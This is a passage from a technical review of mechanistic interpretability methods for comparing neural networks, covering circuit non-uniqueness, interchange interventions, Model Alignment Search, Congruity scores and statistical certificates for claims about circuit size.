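The second strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, as distributed alignment search does. The researchers tested only two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 different placements of these values with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

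They repeated the counts for networks of different sizes:

| Strategy | Median number of explanations, 2 neurons per hidden layer | Median, 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped the largest circuits. None of the networks for which they found an explanation had exactly one interpreted circuit.

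These totals are higher than the number of different algorithms, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. But different algorithms also passed, so two teams could analyse identical copies of this network, report different algorithms, and wrongly conclude that the copies don't match.

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This gives some support to the idea that more demanding tasks leave fewer solutions. They also suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation must account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

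One can also accept several explanations, provided that each predicts how the network behaves and how to change it. That may be enough for an engineer comparing two networks. If the same swaps change both networks' outputs in the same way, it matters less which of several equivalent descriptions is right.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the problem also occurs in language models, which are much larger than the XOR networks, but their results suggest that it may matter less than the counts imply. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model should predict D after a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again.

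They extracted circuits with ACDC, an automated method that tests the connections between a model's components one by one. It replaces the signal at each connection with one from a run in which the repeated words have been scrambled, and removes the connection if the output probabilities hardly change. For each model, the researchers ran ACDC three times on words from each of four frequency bands, from rare to common, and three times on a mixture. This produced 75 circuits across all the models.

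In the largest model, two circuits from different conditions shared on average only 36.6% of the connections that appeared in either. Two circuits from the same condition shared only 38.5%, so most of the variation came from the extraction method and the sample of words. The low overlap between conditions therefore doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

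Tests of what the circuits do also pointed to a single mechanism. When Bayat Makou and colleagues took connections that appeared in the circuits for only one condition and added them to the connections shared by all conditions, accuracy on the other conditions rose 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. In the four larger models, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also indicated that the model's representations of words from different bands were interchangeable.

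A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying an answer from the prompt after one cue and recalling a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, direct tests confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components, and the same circuit analysis detected the difference. In the main experiment, the analysis could still have missed very small differences or differences between features inside a component.

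How researchers evaluate a circuit can also hide such details. A common shortcut keeps all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. This raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the connections ACDC selected.

These results confirm that a circuit isn't unique, even in a model with over a billion parameters. They also show that two different circuits can be samples from one redundant mechanism instead of rival explanations, so a mismatch between the circuits of two separately trained networks is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. But each comparison was between circuits from the same trained model, so this experiment provides no evidence that separately trained networks share a mechanism.

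### Swapping values between two networks

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by intervening on both networks together. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, combines interchange interventions with stitching. The method learns one rotation for each network, Q₁ and Q₂, and swaps part of the first network's activations into the second:

new h₂ = Q₂⁻¹(selected coordinates of Q₁h₁ + remaining coordinates of Q₂h₂)

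Suppose the first network is the earlier one that spreads a + b over two neurons, and a second network keeps a + b in one neuron and c in another. If the first network's partial sum of 7 replaces the second's while the second runs on (1, 2, 3), the second network should return 10. A swap in the opposite direction should work too. Grant trains the rotations on swaps in both directions and within each network, and reports the IIA of the direction that works worst.

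Using interventions to compare two networks doesn't always require a proposed algorithm. Researchers can treat everything that affects the output as a single variable, transfer it from one network to the other, and check whether the receiving network behaves as the sending network would have. To compare a particular variable, such as a count, they still need an algorithm that predicts the effect of changing it.

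Unlike ordinary stitching, Model Alignment Search replaces only some of the receiver's activations, so the transplanted part has to work with the rest. Grant compared the two methods on recurrent networks that saw up to 20 symbols and then had to produce the same number of responses. Stitching was nearly perfect even when the connecting map passed only two dimensions. Model Alignment Search needed at least four, about the same as a distributed alignment search within one network. Grant takes this as evidence that stitching can succeed without matching everything the receiver's behaviour normally depends on.

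The method's results can also differ from similarity scores. When Grant compared a recurrent network with a transformer on the counting task, their hidden layers were fairly alike according to CKA and a similar score, but the IIA was low. The recurrent network carries the count forward in its hidden state. Earlier work found that the transformer recalculates the count from the previous symbols at every step, so changing its hidden state at one step has little effect on later responses. Both networks perform the task almost perfectly, so testing their outputs on it would not show this difference.

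In another comparison, recurrent networks had to produce the original number of responses, that number modulo 4, or that number rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Distributed alignment search could find a variable for the number in each network. Swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well, so the networks had variables with the same meaning but encoded them differently. Testing each network separately against the same algorithm would have missed this difference.

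Grant also trained some 1.5-billion-parameter language models to be toxic and others to be nontoxic, then compared them. The toxic models matched one another better than they matched the nontoxic ones. For the nontoxic models, the difference between same-type and cross-type matches wasn't significant. This is an early demonstration with three copies of each type. Because the two types were trained to write different text, it doesn't show that the method can find a hidden difference between models that behave alike.

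Sometimes researchers can record one system's activations but can't change them, as with many brain recordings. For such cases, Grant adapted the method by training the swaps to produce activations similar to recorded activations that had the right variable values. In artificial networks, this worked better than stitching, but checking that it had worked required intervening on the network that was treated as inaccessible.

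A successful swap also doesn't test the steps before the swapped value. One network might get 7 by adding 5 and 2, while another might look it up in a table. If both store the result along a single direction and later add c to it, swapping the partial sums will work perfectly. To compare how the networks get the partial sum, researchers would have to swap values from earlier in the calculation. Grant adds that the method can't guarantee that the swapped coordinates contain only activity that matters to the output.

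### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva take a different approach to the problem of multiple explanations. Instead of choosing one description of each network, they compare families of networks. Two algorithms are equivalent, on their definition, if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so their method, Congruity, estimates the answer from samples:

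1. Find components of each network that don't affect its performance on the task.
2. Disturb these components in different ways to produce two variants of each network. The variants should still run the original algorithm.
3. Measure how well a linear map can turn one variant's representations into another's. Score 1 if the first network's two variants are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant of the second network, and 0 otherwise.
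4. Do the same starting from the second network, and add the two scores.
5. Repeat all this many times, and let s be the average total, which lies between 0 and 2. Congruity is 1 − |s − 1|.

If the two families are the same, a network's own variant should be closer about half the time, so the average total and the congruity are both about 1. If the algorithms are clearly different, a network's own variant is always closer, so the total is 2 and the congruity is 0.

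Sun and Toneva tested this on their 600 networks that recognise the numbers 1 to 10 in any order. Networks with the same solution had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four solutions that sort the list, and 0.01 between those and the two that rely on counting.

The intermediate value makes sense because the sorting solutions share their first step but check the sorted list differently. One checks that the differences between neighbouring numbers are all equal. Another sorts the list in descending order, adds each number to its position, and checks that the sums are all equal. The score therefore seems to reflect how much of a procedure two networks share, which accuracy on the task could not show.

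However, the known solutions are not completely independent evidence, because Sun and Toneva trained the 100 variants of each solution so that interchange interventions would have the same effects as in the hand-written network. The claim that all 100 run the same algorithm rests partly on the kind of test that Sutter et al. and Méloux et al. criticise.

Next, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit, and that Pythia models of different sizes share a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but the families differ in training data and other design choices, any of which could make their representations less similar. Two Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2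 models, for unclear reasons.

The same congruity value can also mean different things in different experiments. Sun and Toneva measured a congruity of 0.48 between GPT-2's ordinary word prediction and its labelling of parts of speech, which is higher than the average for two ways of checking a sorted list. An engineer would therefore need reference values from similar networks whose algorithms are already known. A high value can be misleading too, because if the distance measured only noise, each comparison would be equally likely to go either way and congruity would be near 1.

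Sun and Toneva proved bounds that relate the distance between two algorithms to the distance between the representations of networks that implement them. The bounds assume, among other things, that the networks' outputs are close. Very different representations then imply different algorithms, as long as small changes to a circuit can't cause large changes in its representations. Similar representations imply similar algorithms only if the networks that implement each algorithm are much alike. They are little evidence when an algorithm is described so vaguely that very different networks fit the description.

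Congruity also requires researchers to know which components don't matter. Sun and Toneva point out that this is easier than finding a minimal circuit, because they can test components one at a time. But this can go wrong in a redundant network. If either of two attention heads is enough to do a job, each looks unimportant when tested alone, even though disturbing both would break the network. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work in which other heads compensated after researchers disabled an important one, so this is a realistic problem.

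Using a linear distance also affects the result. Two modular-addition networks that use circles of different frequencies run the same abstract algorithm, but no linear map relates their circles. If researchers produce variants only by disturbing unused components, each network's variants keep its original frequencies, so the two networks would count as different under Congruity. Sun and Toneva's framework allows more flexible distances, which might reveal the shared algorithm. But a map flexible enough to relate any two sets of representations would also make networks with different algorithms look the same.

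## How much evidence does a claim about internals need?

Suppose researchers run 100 trials of an interchange intervention, each time copying the activations of two attention heads from one run into another, and the output changes as they predicted in 94 trials. They want to claim that the intervention works more than 90% of the time. But if the true rate were exactly 90%, about 12% of such 100-trial tests would still give 94 or more successes.

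In a November 2026 preprint, He and colleagues worked out how many trials a claim like this needs. Readers can check the theorems from the proofs, but the measurements all come from one team, and nobody appears to have replicated the experiments yet.

### Information per trial

The number of trials needed depends on how well an experiment can distinguish the true mechanism from the alternatives that would make the claim false. For each alternative, the average evidence against it from one trial, measured in nats, is the KL divergence between the outcome probabilities under the true mechanism and under that alternative. The smallest of these divergences is the information distance, D*. If several interventions are possible, D* assumes that the experimenter divides the trials among them in the most informative way.

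He and colleagues studied rules that let an experimenter stop at any time and assert the claim, with a probability of at most α of asserting it if it is false. They call such a rule a certificate. If a certificate is sure to confirm a true claim eventually, the average number of trials it needs is at least

log(1/α)/D*

At an error level of 5%, log(1/α) is log 20, or about 3.0. If each trial provides 0.01 nats, the experimenter therefore needs at least 300 trials. The claim about the two heads is close to this case if their true success rate is 94%:

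D* = 0.94·log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06·log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102

| True success rate | D* for the claim "more than 90%" | Minimum average number of trials at 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.0102 | 293 |
| 92% | 0.0024 | 1,260 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,230 |

Halving the gap to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough, because any certificate with a 5% error level will confirm the claim at most 5% of the time.

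He and colleagues' method approaches the formula's minimum only at extremely strict error levels. At a 5% error level, their tests on large language models typically took about three times that minimum.

### Equal outputs from different wiring

D* is exactly zero for the recurrent network and the one-way chain that He and colleagues compared. Each has four units that can be on or off. In the recurrent network, each unit reads the other three and should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The units are noisy and follow this rule 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The tester sets unit 1 and reads it again two updates later.

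Without noise, the output would always equal the input. After the first update, units 2, 3 and 4 each depend on the initial state of unit 1 and of two others. The second update combines these three units, so the initial state of unit 1 enters three times and every other initial state enters twice. Two copies of the same state don't affect whether the total is odd, so they cancel and only the initial state of unit 1 remains. With noise, the output equals the input 57.8% of the time, whatever the other units' initial states.

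In the chain, each unit after the first copies the one before it with a reliability of about 69.7%, and the tester reads unit 3 after two updates. The output equals the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578

He and colleagues chose the reliability to make the two probabilities exactly equal.

The claim is that the recurrent network has positive integrated information, a quantity from a contested theory of consciousness. It measures roughly how much influence over its own states a system loses when it is cut into parts in the least damaging way. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain, because nothing feeds into the chain's unit 1 and cutting the connections into that unit changes nothing. The claim is false for the chain, but both networks have the same output probabilities at this delay, so output readings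 at this delay provide no evidence for the claim. Recording one interior unit distinguishes the networks in about 17 trials, even if the sensor is wrong 10% of the time.

The outputs match only at this delay. The corresponding units of the two networks behave differently one or three updates after the input, so a tester who could read them at those times would find the difference. However, He and colleagues also proved that, for any single delay the tester chooses, every recurrent network of this type has a one-way twin that matches it at that delay. The twin contains a separate copy of all the units for each time step.

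Recording only some of a network's internal units can also leave its internal properties undetermined. In one four-unit example, recordings of three units after a single update were compatible with integrated information values as low as 0 and as high as 1.13 bits. The maximum for four units is 1.21 bits.

### How many components carry the answer?

He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate. To find out which units carry the answer, they let a network read three digits, replaced some of its hidden activations with those from a run on three other digits, and then let it read the rest. Suppose the network reads 110, receives activations from a run on 100, and then reads 100. The string it read, 110100, contains three ones, but 100100 contains two, so the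 swap succeeds if the network answers "even".

In ten of the networks, swapping two units was enough to succeed more than 90% of the time. Nineteen networks needed three units and one needed four. These figures have no sampling error, because the researchers calculated the success rate of every set of units over all 512 combinations of digits.

The researchers ran a similar experiment on GPT-2 small and five other models of the same architecture, which had to complete a sentence with the right name. All six models were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate. The researchers then swapped the outputs of attention heads at the last token. This took two heads in each of the other five models but three in GPT-2 small, where the best pair succeeded only 46.6% of the time.

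OpenAI trained GPT-2 small and a Stanford project trained the others, so the training recipe may explain that difference. The five Stanford models differ only in their random seeds. All five need two heads at a threshold of 90%, but at 95% two of the models need three heads. The best pair of heads succeeds about 91% of the time in those two models, compared with 96% to 98% in the other three.

A small difference in success rates can therefore produce a difference in this count, which He and colleagues call circuit size. In one of the five models, the best pair's success rate was 95.8% halfway through training, fell to 93.7%, and ended at 96.3%. At a threshold of 95%, the model's circuit size went from two to three and back to two, while its accuracy on the task hardly changed. An engineer comparing two networks should look at the success rates as well as the counts.

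The gap between the success rate and the threshold also determines how many swaps are needed. In simulated tests, certifying that three heads suffice in GPT-2 small took about 94,000 swaps, because its best set of three succeeds 90.5% of the time. Certifying that two heads suffice took 391 swaps in the model with the best pair, which succeeds 97.5% of the time.

### Tests on larger language models

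He and colleagues then tested claims about models for which they could not calculate every success rate in advance. They used seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and three tasks: completing a sentence with a name, recalling a country's capital, and answering a multiple-choice question. The procedure had five steps:

1. Search for small sets of heads whose swap seems to change the answer.
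2. Estimate their success rates on a pilot sample.
3. Write down the claims, the candidate sets and the expected number of swaps.
4. Run swaps on new prompts until the evidence is strong enough or the budget runs out.
5. Measure the winning set's success rate on another sample.

The researchers certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps for each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of swaps was within the range they had predicted. The other three claims all concerned a threshold of 98% in the smallest model, where the most frequently tested sets succeeded only about 98.1% of the time. Even 200,000 swaps per claim could not distinguish that rate from the threshold. The researchers also certified claims about the internal mechanism some of these models use to refuse harmful requests.

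The high success rate does not mean that 99% of claims about circuits are true, because He and colleagues wrote down a claim only if the pilot had put a candidate above the threshold, and so expected nearly all of the claims to hold. They also ran each test only once. Finding the candidates took about eight million swaps in searches and pilots, while certifying them took 335,000.

The fresh prompts in step 4 matter because the highest-scoring of many candidates usually looks better than it is. In the six smaller models, the researchers tried the common shortcut of testing all candidates on the same prompts and believing the highest score. They set the threshold half a percentage point above the true rate of the best set, so the claim was false. The shortcut still confirmed it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

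### Why ruling out smaller sets costs more

Researchers need only one working set to certify that some set of three heads suffices. The number of other possible sets, about 10²⁶ for some claims, doesn't affect how much evidence they need. Evidence about a set counts only after the search proposes that set, and earlier proposals get more weight, so the amount of evidence needed depends on how early the search finds a good set.

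To certify that no smaller set suffices, researchers have to rule out every smaller set. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has 336 attention heads, which form 56,280 pairs. For the task of recalling capitals, the costs at a threshold of 90% were:

| Claim | Swaps |
|---|---|
| Some set of at most three heads suffices | 100 |
| No single head suffices | 800 |
| No pair of heads suffices | 114,148 |

The last figure comes to only about two swaps per pair. A pair that works at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to discard it. Testing thousands of pairs doesn't increase the chance of a false conclusion. If the claim is false, at least one pair works, and the researchers would accept the claim only if they wrongly discarded that pair. The probability of that is at most 5%, however many other pairs they test.

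The number of sets still grows quickly with their size, and ruling out every set of three heads in the same model would mean testing another 6.3 million. He and colleagues established the exact circuit size in six of the 16 combinations of model and task they tested. Recalling capitals takes exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and exactly three in the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models, although all three models are at least 99.9% accurate. An exact size combines two or three certificates, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10% or 15%.

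### Testing whether a circuit does the whole job

A set of heads can carry the answer without being able to produce it alone, because the rest of the network keeps running during a swap. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked whether a circuit can do a task when the researcher disables everything outside it. They used three strict tests:

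- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outscore each other equally often.
- **Independence:** without the circuit, the rest of the model should have scores that are statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

The tests covered two circuits that programmers had written into a model by hand and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

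| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-written circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating earlier text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Completing a sentence with a name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

All three tests assume the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against it, so a circuit can pass because the sample is too small. With a certificate, by contrast, too little data leaves the claim unconfirmed. The equivalence test also counts only which score is higher, so a circuit that scored far above the model on half the inputs and far below it on the rest would pass.

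A circuit that fails a test can still be useful. Shi and colleagues found that the four discovered circuits were far from random selections of connections. Two could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

These failures are compatible with He and colleagues' finding that three heads in GPT-2 small carry the name. The three heads only have to pass on information that other components have computed, while a complete circuit must also include those components.

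### Proofs that use an explanation

A proof can cover every input instead of a sample. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and others proved lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers that return the largest number in a list. Running the network on every list would also prove its accuracy, but the proof would be long. For lists of four numbers between 1 and 64, for example, it would take 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million.

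An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. Suppose the explanation is that an attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. A program that receives the weights and this explanation can check how well the head separates each pair of numbers, and there are only 4,096 ordered pairs. The program then assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. The resulting bound is therefore valid even if the explanation is wrong, though it will be weak.

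Gross and others found that a better understanding of the network allowed more efficient proofs, and that researchers could use the tightness of the bound to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for judging explanations, regardless of how researchers arrived at them, and cites further work on it by Wu and others and by Jaburi and others.

The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. Suppose 100 unexplained terms can each change a logit by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs were random, their total effect would typically be about 1, but a worst-case proof has to allow for 10. Gross and others studied only a toy task and networks without MLPs, and they suggest that larger models may need guarantees about typical cases rather than worst cases.

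Such a proof establishes a fact about outputs, as equivalence checking does. The evidence about the internals comes from how short the proof is and how tight its bound is. Suppose an engineer tries to explain network D the same way as A, as splitting x into positive and negative parts and recombining them. For inputs up to 10, each of D's two extra neurons can change the output by up to 9. A verifier that treats them separately can prove only that the output is within 9 of x. If the explanation adds that the two neurons cancel, the verifier can prove that the output is exactly x. The engineer can tell from the weak bound that the first explanation leaves out part of D.

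### Two networks with the same circuit size

If certificates show that two networks have different circuit sizes, the networks differ in at least that respect, though the difference may be small if a success rate is near the threshold. Equal sizes are much weaker evidence that the networks match. Network A and the shifted network relu(x + 1) − relu(−x − 1) − 1 both compute x, and each needs both hidden neurons to transfer the output between positive and negative inputs. But their neurons switch at different input values, and their hidden layers are not linearly equivalent.

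The positions of the heads also suggest that the five Stanford models have a similar arrangement. In four of them, the pair that carries the name has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10. In the fifth, the heads are in layers 8 and 9. GPT-2 small uses one head in layer 7 and two in layer 8. But the positions don't show that the five models' heads encode the name in the same way. Each swap used two runs of the same model, so nobody tested whether one model's activations would work in another.

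The earlier steps could also differ. Swapping heads at the last token transfers a result but doesn't show how the network computed it from the earlier words. The candidates also didn't include MLPs, which may do part of the computation. A certificate covers only prompts from the same source as the test prompts. For the name task, those were sentences built from 12 templates.

Some certificates depend on stronger assumptions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) presents a procedure that keeps intervening until all the causal models that still fit the data agree. If none of the candidate models is right, the procedure can still finish normally, without any warning that its certificate is void.

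The method from He and colleagues needs only a series of successes and failures, so researchers could also use it to certify swaps between two networks, such as those in Model Alignment Search. They would have to train the map between the networks before testing it on new inputs. But a certificate would guard only against a lucky sample, not against a map that does the computation itself. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps succeeded in every test swap, even on language models with random weights, and a certificate would have correctly confirmed their high success rate.
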